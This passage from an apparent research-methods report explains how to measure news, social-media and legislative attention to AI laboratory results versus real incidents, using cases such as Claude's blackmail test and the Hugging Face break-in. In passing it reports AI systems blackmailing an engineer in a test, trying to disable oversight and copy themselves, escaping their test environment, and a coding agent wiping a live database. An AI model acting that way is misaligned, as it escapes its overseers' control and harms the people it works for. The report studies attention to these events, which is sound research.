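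The clip also came at a busy time for Anthropic. On 9 February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team there, had resigned with a public letter saying "the world is in peril". Bluesky posts mentioning Claude were rising in early 2026 anyway, and Huynh and colleagues found that they settled at a higher level. A researcher who compared posts about "Claude" before and after the clip would probably mistake some of this growth for an effect of the clip. Searching for McGregor's name, or for "Claude" together with "kill", would avoid most of the problem.

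Green argues that plain speech turned a little-noticed test result into a crisis. Plain speech plausibly helped the clip spread, since a spoken "yes" is easier to pass on than a long technical document. But the blackmail test had already made news around the world in May 2025, and Sharma's resignation and ControlAI's following could also explain the clip's success.

The case is evidence against the idea that laboratory results get one burst of attention and then fade. A 90-day window starting on 22 May 2025 would have closed in August and missed the clip. Renewed attention like this needs its own short window, as does the Senate hearing after the Hugging Face attack, and should be reported beside the original burst.

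### Setting the clip beside the Replit deletion

The Replit deletion is a good comparison for the clip because it also spread through posts on X. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor and Replit customer, described how the company's coding agent had wiped his live database. The public heard about the deletion from the person it had harmed, whereas a campaign group publicized the clip.

No published view count for Lemkin's posts seems to come with a date and a saved copy of the page. The clip's count of 3.7 million views doesn't either, so nobody can yet say which spread further. If the original posts are still online, a researcher could settle this by reading both view counts on the same day. Lemkin's posts have had about seven more months to collect views, but this probably matters little if most views come in the first few days.

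Lemkin wrote several posts as events unfolded, and several accounts uploaded the same clip, so comparing the most viewed post about each story would be simpler than adding up the views of every post. The number of accounts that shared or quoted those posts would be a useful second measure, because a large account can get many views without persuading anyone to share the story. The researcher should also record how many followers each poster had. If ControlAI had ten times Lemkin's audience, equal view counts would suggest that his story was more interesting.

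### Why technical communities are a poor guide

A software investor's followers are more likely than most people to care about a deleted database, and they may post about it for days while the general public hears nothing. On Bluesky, 21.1% of accounts in the general AI group posted about DeepSeek, about 50 times the 0.4% in the marine biology group, even though the story had moved the stock market and led the news. The gap would probably be wider for a story that stayed within technology circles. Even the marine biologists were unusual, since they had joined Bluesky and were prominent enough for someone to recommend them.

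Programmers may post more about coding agents that delete data, while people who worry about AI risk may post more about models that resist being shut down. If the study mainly covers one of these communities, the type of event that community discusses more will seem to have attracted more attention overall.

### Asking people what they have heard

A survey can reach people who saw a story but did not respond to it online. Pollsters usually ask people how much they have heard about something, with answers such as "a lot", "a little" and "nothing at all". A representative sample also includes people who don't use X, Reddit or Bluesky.

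A September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults found that 69% had followed the calls for a slowdown in AI development. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. The debate had therefore spread far beyond specialists, but the figure can't be used to tell which events spread it, because by then people could have heard about the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and much else. Polls that ask about the blackmail test or the Replit deletion by name are hard to find, if there are any.

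Questions like this overstate attention because some people claim to have heard of things they haven't. They may want to seem informed, or confuse one AI story with another. A survey can estimate how common this is by including an invented event. If a share f of people who haven't heard of an event say that they have, then:

true awareness = (reported awareness − f) ÷ (1 − f)

With an f of 20%, for example, the 69% would fall to about 61%. The error matters more for obscure events. Suppose that 60% of people have heard of one event and 5% have heard of another, and that for each event, 10% of those who haven't heard of it say they have. The survey results would be 64% and 14.5%. The first event is 12 times as well known as the second, but would seem only about four times as well known.

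"Followed" is also a broad word, since it could cover someone who read every article and someone who half heard a radio bulletin. An open question, such as "What news about AI do you remember from the past month?", is stricter because it gives no hints. It should come before any question that names specific events. It will miss people who would have recognised a story if reminded, so the open and prompted questions give rough lower and upper limits, respectively, on how many people noticed the story.

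The timing of a survey also affects the comparison. A survey in October 2026 that asked about both cases would test memory of one disclosed three months earlier and of the blackmail test, disclosed 17 months earlier. Asking about each event two weeks after its disclosure would be fairer, but it's too late to do that for the blackmail test. Future surveys could ask every month about newly disclosed laboratory results and real incidents.

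They should also ask people who have heard of an event whether they think anyone was actually harmed. The February clip described a simulation, but some people who scrolled past it may have thought Claude had threatened a real engineer. If many people who remember the blackmail test think the threat was real, the test may have drawn attention partly because they mistook it for a real incident.

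## Counting mentions by legislators

Surveys and social media show what the public noticed about an AI event. To find out what legislators noticed, a researcher has to search their debates, hearings, bills and letters. Most of these records are free, but they are spread across many websites, and some appear months late.

### The records and their delays

| Record | What it contains | Usual delay |
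|---|---|---|
| Congressional Record | Speeches on the floor of the US House and Senate | A day |
| Written testimony | Prepared statements by witnesses at US hearings | None, or a few days |
| Official hearing transcripts | Members' questions and witnesses' answers | Months, sometimes over a year |
| Bill texts | Proposed laws, often with the date of the draft | A few days |
| Letters to companies | Questions and demands from members or committees | None, if the senders publish them |
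| Hansard | Debates in the British Parliament | A few hours |
| European Parliament's verbatim reports | Speeches in full sittings, in the language each speaker used | About a day |
| US state legislatures | Bills, and often video of hearings without a transcript | Varies by state |

The Congressional Record doesn't cover committee hearings, where members question witnesses, and official hearing transcripts are slow to be published. *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2025), the printed record of a hearing on 5 June 2025, has no publication date on its title page, so a researcher can't easily tell when it became available to search. Written answers to follow-up questions also take time. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) answered one congressman's questions eleven weeks after he testified for Anthropic.

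Unofficial transcripts come out much sooner than official ones. *Transcript* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025), a lightly edited text of a House hearing on DeepSeek, appeared the day after the hearing, and *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) appeared three days after a more recent one. But journalists transcribe the hearings that interest them, so they would probably miss a single question about AI in a hearing on farming.

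These delays would bias the comparison. A researcher relying on official transcripts in October 2026 would find many more hearings from 2025 than from the previous month, and would undercount mentions of the Hugging Face attack relative to the blackmail test. Using the same mix of quickly published sources for both events, then repeating the count a year later, would be better. Legislatures also take long summer breaks, so a fair comparison covers the same number of sitting days, rather than calendar days, for each event.

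Legislators' letters to companies have no central archive. Members post them on their own websites, and most researchers will learn of them from the news. A count based on news reports misses letters that no journalist covered, so it partly measures news volume again. Checking the websites of a fixed list of members and committees avoids this problem but is tedious.

### What the AI Index counts

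Stanford University's annual AI Index contains the best-known count of AI mentions by legislators. Its researchers count yearly mentions of "artificial intelligence", in the local language, in the proceedings of national legislatures. The 2025 edition covered 75 countries and found 1,889 mentions in 2024, up 21.3% from 1,557 in 2023. The previous edition reported 2,175 for 2023, so figures from different editions can't be combined into one series.

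A count of the words "artificial intelligence" can't show whether laboratory results or real incidents drew more attention. In a British debate on 8 January 2026, one speaker cited the blackmail test and another cited the 2025 espionage campaign. Both speeches would add to the count in the same way, as would a speech about AI in schools. Yearly totals also can't show whether mentions rose in the days and weeks after an event, when any response to it should appear.

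Searching for the events by name has the same problems as a news search. The speaker who raised the blackmail test in January referred to "an Anthropic AI system", so a search for "Claude" and "blackmail" could miss him. Later that month Baroness Foster described the espionage campaign as a "cyber attack", so a search for "espionage" could miss her remarks. Parliamentary records are small enough that a researcher can instead search for "Anthropic", "OpenAI" and a few similar words and read every result.

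A broad count like Stanford's works as a denominator, as the total number of AI articles does for news coverage. It should cover the same records and months as the count for the event.

### Coding each mention

A legislator may mention an incident or study in half a sentence of a speech or make it the whole subject of an investigation. Three facts about each mention are worth recording.

- Who speaks: a member of the legislature or an invited witness. Members choose what to raise, but a witness from Anthropic who describes one of Anthropic's tests reveals little about what legislators had noticed.
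- The role of the event: an illustration or the reason for acting. A simple check is to delete the reference and see what remains. A speech about superintelligence would lose one example, while a letter demanding an explanation of a break-in would have no subject left.
- What follows: a remark, a letter, an inquiry, a bill or a law.

Legislators' remarks and formal inquiries should be counted separately. An inquiry can take months of staff time and force a company to hand over documents, while a remark may take ten seconds and doesn't commit the speaker to anything. Suppose legislators mention one event in 12 passing remarks, and another in two remarks and one formal inquiry. In a simple total, the first event leads by 12 to 3. If an inquiry counts as five remarks, the first event still leads by 12 to 7, but if it counts as 20, the second leads by 22 to 12. The ranking depends on this weight,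 and nobody has a principled way to choose it.

Inquiries also generate remarks, so adding the two together can count one decision many times. If a committee investigates an event and its members mention it 40 times in one hearing, the total includes the inquiry and all 40 mentions. Counting each speaker once per hearing limits this, and remarks, letters, inquiries and bills should appear in separate columns.

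Some dated examples, coded in this way, are:

| Date | Who | Event cited | Type of event | Role | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2025 | Rep. Neal Dunn | Blackmail test | Laboratory result | Illustration | Question at a US House hearing |
| 26 November 2025 | House Homeland Security Committee | Espionage with Claude Code | Real incident | Reason for acting | Letter asking Anthropic to testify |
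| 10 December 2025 | Speaker in a British debate | Espionage with Claude Code | Real incident | Illustration | Remark |
| 8 January 2026 | Lord Goldsmith | Blackmail test | Laboratory result | Illustration | Remark |
| 8 January 2026 | Lord Clement-Jones | Espionage with Claude Code | Real incident | Illustration | Remark |
| 29 January 2026 | Baroness Foster | Espionage with Claude Code | Real incident | Illustration | Remark |
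| 23 July 2026 | Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Hugging Face attack | Mixed case | Stated reason | Bill |
| 10 August 2026 | 29 House Democrats | Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches | Mixed cases | Reason for acting | Letters |
| 9 September 2026 | Sen. Josh Hawley | Hugging Face attack | Mixed case | Reason for acting | Inquiry |
| 6 October 2026 | Australian joint committee | Medicare portal breach | Mixed case | Reason for part of the hearing | Hearing |

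In the table, the blackmail test appears only as an illustration, while real incidents and mixed cases also prompted letters and an inquiry. This difference is suggestive, but the table isn't a full count, and official actions are easier to find than passing remarks because the people who take them issue press releases.

### Citations of the blackmail test

The blackmail test came up in Congress within five weeks. On 25 June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Zvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions* reports that Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about the paper in which Claude "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer" and about research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something activates them. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* also reports that Dunn raised the blackmail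 test.

The test did not prompt the hearing, whose official transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), refers to the contest with China in its title. But several members, including Dunn, worried about losing control of AI. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix*, and Moran asked about AI systems that automate AI research. The hearing took place more than a year before the Hugging Face attack.

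The House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026 also arose from a warning by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human control. Lord Fairfax had asked the government about AI safety after that warning (Hansard, 2026). Lord Goldsmith then offered the blackmail test as a glimpse of "what losing control looks like" (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026), and correctly described it as an experiment.

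Lord Clement-Jones cited the espionage campaign in the same debate. A speaker in the December debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *AI Safety* had already cited it to argue that the consequences of AI were "no longer theoretical", a claim that the blackmail test can't support.

Campaign groups can also affect how often legislators mention an event. When the Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligent AI on 29 January, Lord Hunt, who had asked for the debate, thanked ControlAI for its support, and Baroness Foster also thanked the group shortly before citing the espionage campaign (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). ControlAI also shared the February clip about the blackmail test. If one organisation briefs ten speakers, their ten mentions are closer to one decision by the organisation than to ten independent signs of interest. The researcher can record such thanks and repeat the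 count without those speakers.

Nobody seems to have written a letter, opened an inquiry or introduced a bill mainly because of the blackmail test, but laboratory results do appear in arguments for bills. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) includes a supporter's statement that models "in controlled testing" had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. A coder who recorded only the event named by the sponsors would miss this statement.

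### Letters, an inquiry and a hearing

The espionage campaign drew an official response in 13 days. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify on 17 December, in a letter that presented the request as a response to the campaign. The planned hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services, so the campaign may not have been the reason for holding it.

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems, 29 House Democrats wrote to both companies. The legislators asked how the models had escaped and called for congressional hearings, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). In the letter to Anthropic, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published, they demanded a full investigation into the company's culpability. The letters came 25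 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but only 11 days after Anthropic disclosed its own breaches. The legislators may have been responding to the second disclosure, or to the involvement of a second company.

Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management, wrote to Sam Altman on 9 September. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) describes a six-page letter with a deadline of 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* adds that the letter contained demands for records and 16 detailed questions.

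By then 55 days had passed since Hugging Face's disclosure. Hawley said he was acting on "new, disturbing evidence" and cited the independent assessment of the attack that the research organisation METR had published two weeks earlier. A count limited to the 14 days after the first disclosure would miss his inquiry. A longer window would include it, but researchers might then attribute to the break-in attention that depended on METR's findings about how the agents had worked together.

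AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were also responding to warnings from Jacob Coxon, who had announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. That seems plausible for some of that week's activity, but less so for Hawley's letter, because Hawley's staff would have had about a day to write six pages on a different company.

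The Australian case began with a breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed the portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and emailed the government on 10 September. The prime minister made the breach public less than two weeks before the hearing. OpenAI said the breach happened while it was evaluating the model, which makes this a mixed case.

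On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome.

Only part of the hearing was about the breach. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the committee was examining AI's effects on Australia more broadly and that arts organisations testified about copyright. The researcher should count only the questions about the breach, and treat OpenAI's appearance, rather than the whole inquiry, as the official response to it.

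### A bill that predates the news

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had carried out the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. In their announcement, the sponsors presented the bill as a response to the attack and to an earlier dispute in which the government had restricted two Anthropic models. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* called the attack "the trigger".

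Every page of the posted draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped "July 13, 2026 (1:07 p.m.)", three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The attack had barely finished when the draft was stamped, so it almost certainly didn't inspire the text.

Moran had been working on the subject for longer. The draft of his *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 23 June. Mark Beall, whose advocacy group backed the shutdown bill, had testified at the June 2025 hearing where Dunn raised the blackmail test. The people behind the bill were discussing the loss of control over AI a year before the attack, though this doesn't show that the blackmail test led to the bill.

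The wording also fits the earlier date. A "covered incident" under the bill must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that the Hugging Face attack may therefore not qualify. The exclusion might not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. But someone drafting a bill in response to this attack would very likely have made clear that it was covered.

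*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival proposal from the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar gap. It counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". Misbehaviour like that in the blackmail test would normally fall outside both definitions. Legislators may therefore cite laboratory results as a reason to worry while writing laws that don't require companies to report such results.

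The opposite timing error is just as easy to make. Virtualization & Cloud Review's headline *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) puts the bill's introduction before the breach, although the article gives the correct order. The bill was drafted before the disclosure and introduced after it.

The attack could still have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill, how many people supported it and how widely the press covered it. Two weeks later Lieu was using further break-ins to argue for passing it within the year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 26 November. The bill is best coded as "bill, attack as stated reason, text older than disclosure". Recording only that it came seven days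 after the disclosure would credit the attack with text that had already been written.

### Focusing events

Political scientists have studied this pattern outside AI. John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that advocates often have a proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Thomas Birkland developed the related idea of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. The harm is concentrated in a place or a community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time.

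The shared timing leaves officials and interest groups little chance to contain the story before the public hears it. Groups that want change can then use the event to press for action. Birkland found that events differ in how much they change the discussion in Congress, partly because only some problems have an organised community of experts and advocates.

The blackmail test meets several of these conditions. It was sudden and unusual, the public and policymakers heard of it together, and it suggested that worse could follow. However, no place or community suffered harm from it. The Hugging Face attack had a victim, though the public learned of the break-in five days before it learned who was responsible. The Medicare breach fits the timing condition poorly because OpenAI knew of it for weeks before telling anyone in Australia.

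On Birkland's account, then, the Hugging Face attack should influence legislators more than the blackmail test, but a laboratory result can still have some effect. To test this fairly, coders would have to score the conditions before looking at the legislative record, because if they call an event "focusing" on the grounds that Congress reacted to it, no result could contradict the theory.

### Whether legislators lead or follow

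Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads? Who Follows?*, tested whether legislators follow the public's attention or direct it. They collected Twitter posts from 2013 and 2014 by members of the US Congress, media outlets and several groups of citizens, including supporters of each party. Software sorted the posts into 100 topics by which words tended to appear together. This gave the researchers a daily measure of each group's attention to each political issue.

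They then used vector autoregression, a method that predicts each group's attention today from every group's attention on previous days. In a simplified form with one day's delay, the equation for legislators is:

Lₜ = a + b Lₜ₋₁ + c Pₜ₋₁ + d Mₜ₋₁ + error

Here L, P and M are the shares of posts by legislators, the public and the media that are about an issue, and t is the day. If c is above zero, a rise in public attention predicts a rise in legislators' attention the next day, after allowing for what legislators and the media were already discussing. A matching equation for the public estimates legislators' influence on public attention.

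Barberá and colleagues found that legislators were more likely to follow public discussion than to lead it, even after accounting for the media. They also responded more to their own party's supporters than to the general public. If the same is true of AI, an event discussed widely among a party's supporters should draw more remarks from that party's legislators than an equally widely discussed event that spreads mainly among other people.

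The result concerns posts, which take a legislator very little effort, and it may not extend to inquiries or bills. Legislators posting after the public also doesn't prove that the public influenced them. For example, a company might disclose a break-in on Monday, with the public posting about it that evening and congressional offices approving their statements on Tuesday. The public would then appear to lead even if every office had reacted directly to the disclosure.

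The official responses of 2026 don't all fit the pattern either. The AI Kill Switch Act was drafted before the public knew of the attack, and Australians learned of the Medicare breach from their prime minister.

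## Testing whether the difference is real

Suppose the real incidents on the list average three times as many articles as the laboratory results. Real incidents may generally draw more coverage, but the gap could also come from one enormous story, or from something else the incidents have in common, such as a link to a famous company.

### A few events get most of the attention

Studies of other kinds of news show how unequal coverage usually is. In *Why Do Some Terrorist Attacks Receive More Media Attention Than Others?*, Kearns, Betus and Lemieux (2019) counted American newspaper and CNN.com articles about 136 terrorist attacks in the United States. The average was 26 articles per attack, but the median was 3.5, and more than a quarter of the attacks got no coverage. The Boston Marathon bombing and the Fort Hood shooting together accounted for 24% of the articles. In a sample of ten attacks,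 the Boston bombing's 460 articles would add 46 to the average.

*Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) matched English-language articles to 470 natural disasters and terrorist attacks from early 2020. The median event had 13 articles and the most covered had 2,405. The mean works out at about 40, three times the median.

Online attention is just as uneven. Miotto and Altmann (2014), in *Predictability of extreme events in social media*, studied views of YouTube videos and scientific papers, votes on programming questions and posts in discussion groups. Among the most popular items, the pattern was roughly:

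share of items above a high level that also reach k times that level ≈ k^(−α)

If α is 1, a tenth of the items above a given high level of attention reach ten times that level. Miotto and Altmann estimated values of α from 0.50 to 4.36. When α is below 1, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of a sample tends to keep growing as the sample gets larger. Miotto and Altmann also followed 120 videos that each had 50 views two days after publication, and two months later their view counts differed widely. Two similar AI events could also end up with very different amounts of attention by chance, so one matched pair is weak evidence of a real difference.

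Medians are less sensitive to giant stories, but they are accurate only if the data include the small ones. According to *Modelling of temporal fluctuation scaling in online news network* (2018), Event Registry treats a group of articles as an event only if it contains at least five. If more laboratory results than incidents fall short of five, the median for laboratory results will be too high relative to the median for incidents. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, probably understates how much coverage the biggest stories got. According to Richards and colleagues, one prolific submitter said they stopped looking for reports on an incident when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

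### Comparing pairs by their ratios

With matched pairs, the researcher can divide the laboratory result's coverage by the real incident's. Here are five invented pairs:

| Pair | Articles on laboratory result | Articles on real incident | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50 | 8 |
| 2 | 150 | 50 | 3 |
| 3 | 60 | 120 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 30 | 3,000 | 0.01 |
| Total | 680 | 3,420 | |

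Real incidents drew five times as much coverage in total as laboratory results, but without the fifth pair, laboratory results lead by 650 to 420. Averaging the pairs' ratios doesn't help, because the result depends on which figure is divided by which. The average ratio of laboratory to real-incident coverage is 2.3, which seems to favour laboratory results, but the average ratio of real-incident to laboratory coverage is 21, which favours real incidents.

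Logarithms remove this contradiction because a ratio of 8 and a ratio of 1/8 are then equally far from zero, in opposite directions. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean:

geometric mean = (8 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01)^(1/5) ≈ 0.47

The median ratio is 0.5. By both the median and the geometric mean, the laboratory result in a typical pair drew about half as much coverage as the real incident. The median is less sensitive to extreme ratios. If the last ratio were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the geometric mean would rise to 0.75, but the median would stay at 0.5.

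Five pairs are too few to make either figure precise. A standard 95% confidence interval for the geometric mean runs from about 0.02 to 12, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for either type.

The sign test is a simpler check that ignores the size of each ratio and counts how many pairs favour each type. If neither type had an advantage, each pair would be like a coin toss. Real incidents lead in three of the five pairs, which is as even a split as five pairs allow, so the two-sided p-value is 1. Even if all five pairs favoured the same type, p would be 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With six pairs, p would fall below 0.05 only if all six favoured the same type.

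A realistic study would need many more pairs. If laboratory results truly led in 70% of pairs, a study of 20 pairs would give a significant result only about 42% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 50 pairs. A small study that finds no significant difference is therefore poor evidence that the two types draw equal attention. The significance test assumes that the pairs are independent, so only one of the blackmail test's two possible pairings should be included.

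Many events will have no legislative mentions, and zero has no logarithm, so these counts need adjusting. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, added 0.5 to each count of social media posts before taking logarithms. If one event has 10 mentions and its partner has none, adding 0.5 gives a ratio of 10.5 ÷ 0.5 = 21, while adding 1 gives 11. The choice of constant is arbitrary and changes the geometric mean, but it doesn't affect the sign test.

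### What else could explain the gap

A difference in coverage between two groups of events can be due to some other difference between the groups. Eisensee and Strömberg found that, in American television news from 1968 to 2002, a disaster in Africa needed about 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get equal coverage. Cai and colleagues looked at American news coverage in 2020 and found that disasters in richer countries got more coverage, with no significant bias against Africa once they allowed for national income. Income may explain much of the apparent effect of geography, although the two studies cover different periods and Eastern Europe was of special interest to Americans during the Cold War.

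Several factors could mislead the AI comparison in the same way.

Severity will still differ within matched pairs, which matters because the number of deaths was one of the best predictors of coverage in Cai and colleagues' data. One remedy is to compare laboratory results with only the least harmful real incidents. If even those incidents draw more attention than the laboratory results, severity can't be the whole explanation.

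Novelty matters because the first event of its kind is bigger news than the fifth. Coders can record how many similar events were already public, so that the researcher can compare first-of-their-kind incidents with first-of-their-kind studies.

A vivid event can draw more coverage than a more severe one. The eruption of the Taal volcano in the Philippines in January 2020 killed one person, by Cai and colleagues' figures, and drew 2,617 articles. An earthquake in Turkey twelve days later killed 41 people and drew 1,100 articles. The analysis should therefore also include the scores raters gave during the matching for how striking each story is.

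A product launch on the same day can inflate coverage of a laboratory result. Journalists were going to write about Claude Opus 4 anyway, and the system card released with the model included the blackmail test. Counting only articles mainly about the test removes some of this effect. The researcher can also check whether companies' test results usually get more coverage when published on launch days than on other days.

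A company's fame affects both how much coverage an incident gets and which incidents people know about. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the American financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. But the researchers warn that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The best remedy is to pair events at the same company. If that isn't possible, the number of articles that mentioned the company in the month before the event is a reasonable measure of its fame.

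Company publicity can also distort the comparison, because a company may brief journalists on its test results and say as little as possible about its accidents. Coders should record who disclosed each event and whether a press release or briefing came with it. Comparing events that outside researchers or victims disclosed would reduce this distortion.

Competing news can reduce the coverage an incident or study receives. *Understanding news story chains using information retrieval and network clustering techniques* (2018) describes news production as still largely a zero-sum game, in which more attention to one event means less for another. Kearns and colleagues thought this competition too difficult to include in their model. A rough remedy is to record whether another story dominated the front pages in the three days after each disclosure, and to repeat the analysis without the events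 for which one did.

Growth in AI coverage favours recent events. Allaham and colleagues cite several studies that found a sharp rise in such coverage. Pairing events within 60 days of each other removes most of this bias, and so does dividing each event's article count by the total number of AI articles. But dividing makes the problem of competing news worse, because a huge AI story in the same week raises the total and lowers an event's share even if its own count stays the same.

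### Adjusting for several factors at once

A regression estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. For article counts, it could look like this:

log(expected articles) = log(all AI articles in the window) + a + b × type + c × severity + d × novelty + …

Type is 1 for a laboratory result and 0 for a real incident. Among events that are otherwise alike, e^b is the ratio of coverage of laboratory results to coverage of real incidents, so a b of −0.7 would mean that laboratory results get about half as much coverage. The first term on the right allows for the growth in AI news. Abraham and colleagues used a similar term in their model of deepfake incidents to allow for the growing use of deepfake software.

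The Poisson model, the simplest model for counts, assumes that the variance equals the mean. Kearns and colleagues' data had a mean of 26 articles, which would imply a standard deviation of about 5, but the actual standard deviation was 62. They used a negative binomial model, which allows for this extra variation and would suit AI events too.

The results from Kearns and colleagues show how much an estimate can depend on the other factors in the model. With no other factors, attacks by Muslim perpetrators got 611% more coverage than other attacks. When they allowed for arrests, government targets and deaths, the figure fell to 357%, and with further sets of factors it ranged from 214% to 334%. Repeating the main analysis without the Boston and Fort Hood attacks gave 369%. The direction is fairly convincing because it never changed, but the size is uncertain, and only 17 of the 136 attacks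 had Muslim perpetrators.

None of these models had more than seven factors. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per factor, so a model of 30 AI events could include about three factors, one of which has to be the type of event. Only seven of the ten events dated and coded earlier aren't mixed cases, so a model with the type of event and all the factors above would have more unknowns than events.

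Adding events doesn't help much to separate the effects of two factors that nearly always occur together. In Cai and colleagues' model of American coverage of terrorist attacks abroad, the estimated effect of trade with the affected country was larger than that of the number of deaths, but it wasn't statistically significant. The model also included whether the country borders the United States. Only Canada and Mexico do, and both are among the United States' biggest trading partners, so the model probably couldn't separate the effect of trade from that of a shared border. Similarly, if companies disclose nearly every laboratory result and victims disclose nearly every incident, no regression can separate the effect of the type of event from that of who disclosed it.

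Cai and colleagues started with 47 possible factors and used an algorithm to choose among them. With a few dozen AI events, the same kind of search would very likely pick some factors that fit only by chance. It is safer to choose two or three factors before seeing the counts, and to publish the estimate both with and without those factors.

### Attention per event, total attention and policy

The claim that real incidents "get more attention" than laboratory results needs different evidence depending on what people mean by it. They may mean that a typical incident gets more attention than a typical laboratory result, or that incidents as a group get more than laboratory results as a group. Some also mean that attention to incidents changes policy.

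Suppose the press covers 200 laboratory results with an average of 10 articles, and 40 real incidents with an average of 30. The average incident gets three times as much coverage as the average laboratory result, but laboratory results get more in total, with 2,000 articles to 1,200. Coverage per event is the useful measure for a company deciding whether to publish one more test, while the total is more useful for finding out what most people read about AI risk.

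The two questions also require different statistics. The median describes a typical event, but multiplying it by the number of events doesn't give the total. Very widely read stories can distort an estimate of the typical event, but they belong in the total because people did read them.

To support the claim about policy, a researcher has to show that officials would have acted differently with less coverage. A bill that follows a burst of news isn't enough, since its sponsors may have drafted it earlier, as with the AI Kill Switch Act. Eisensee and Strömberg addressed this problem for disasters by comparing American relief for those that coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games, with relief for those that didn't. The Olympics don't affect how destructive a disaster is, so the difference in aid probably came from the difference in coverage. Researchers could similarly compare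 official responses to AI incidents that became public in busy and quiet news weeks, if there were enough incidents.

### An experiment on news coverage

King and colleagues tested a different link, from news coverage to public discussion. They recruited 48 mostly small American media outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. For each trial, they picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and two to five outlets agreed on a subject and each wrote an article. They then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news on that policy area. They tossed a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish in, and used the other week as the control.

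They ran 35 such trials between October 2014 and March 2016. The outlets published an average of 10.66 articles on the policy area in weeks with the extra stories, compared with 7.72 in control weeks. Twitter posts about the policy area rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect had almost disappeared by the sixth. Over the whole week there were 13,166 extra posts, which equals 62.7% of an average day's volume but only a 10.4% rise for the week.

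The estimate is also imprecise. King and colleagues note that a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to twice the estimate. They kept adding trials until the results were statistically significant, which tends to make an estimate somewhat too large.

Because a coin flip set the timing, the experiment is good evidence that more news coverage can cause more public discussion on social media. Only about 570 of the extra posts were about the specific subject of the articles, so searching for an event by name may miss most of the discussion it starts.

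The experiment doesn't show which type of AI event draws more discussion. None of the 11 policy areas was AI, the articles weren't breaking news, and the experiment compared extra articles with no extra articles. It measured the number of posts and didn't test whether any law or official decision changed.

A similar experiment could address the question more directly. Outlets could write one feature about a laboratory result and another about a real incident, then toss a coin to decide which to publish in the first week and which in the second. Coverage would be equal by design, so any consistent difference in posts would come from the stories. The experiment would probably need more than 35 trials, because the difference in effect between two articles is likely to be smaller than between publishing an article and publishing none. The result would apply only to features that can be held for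 a week.

### Why one attention score is a mistake

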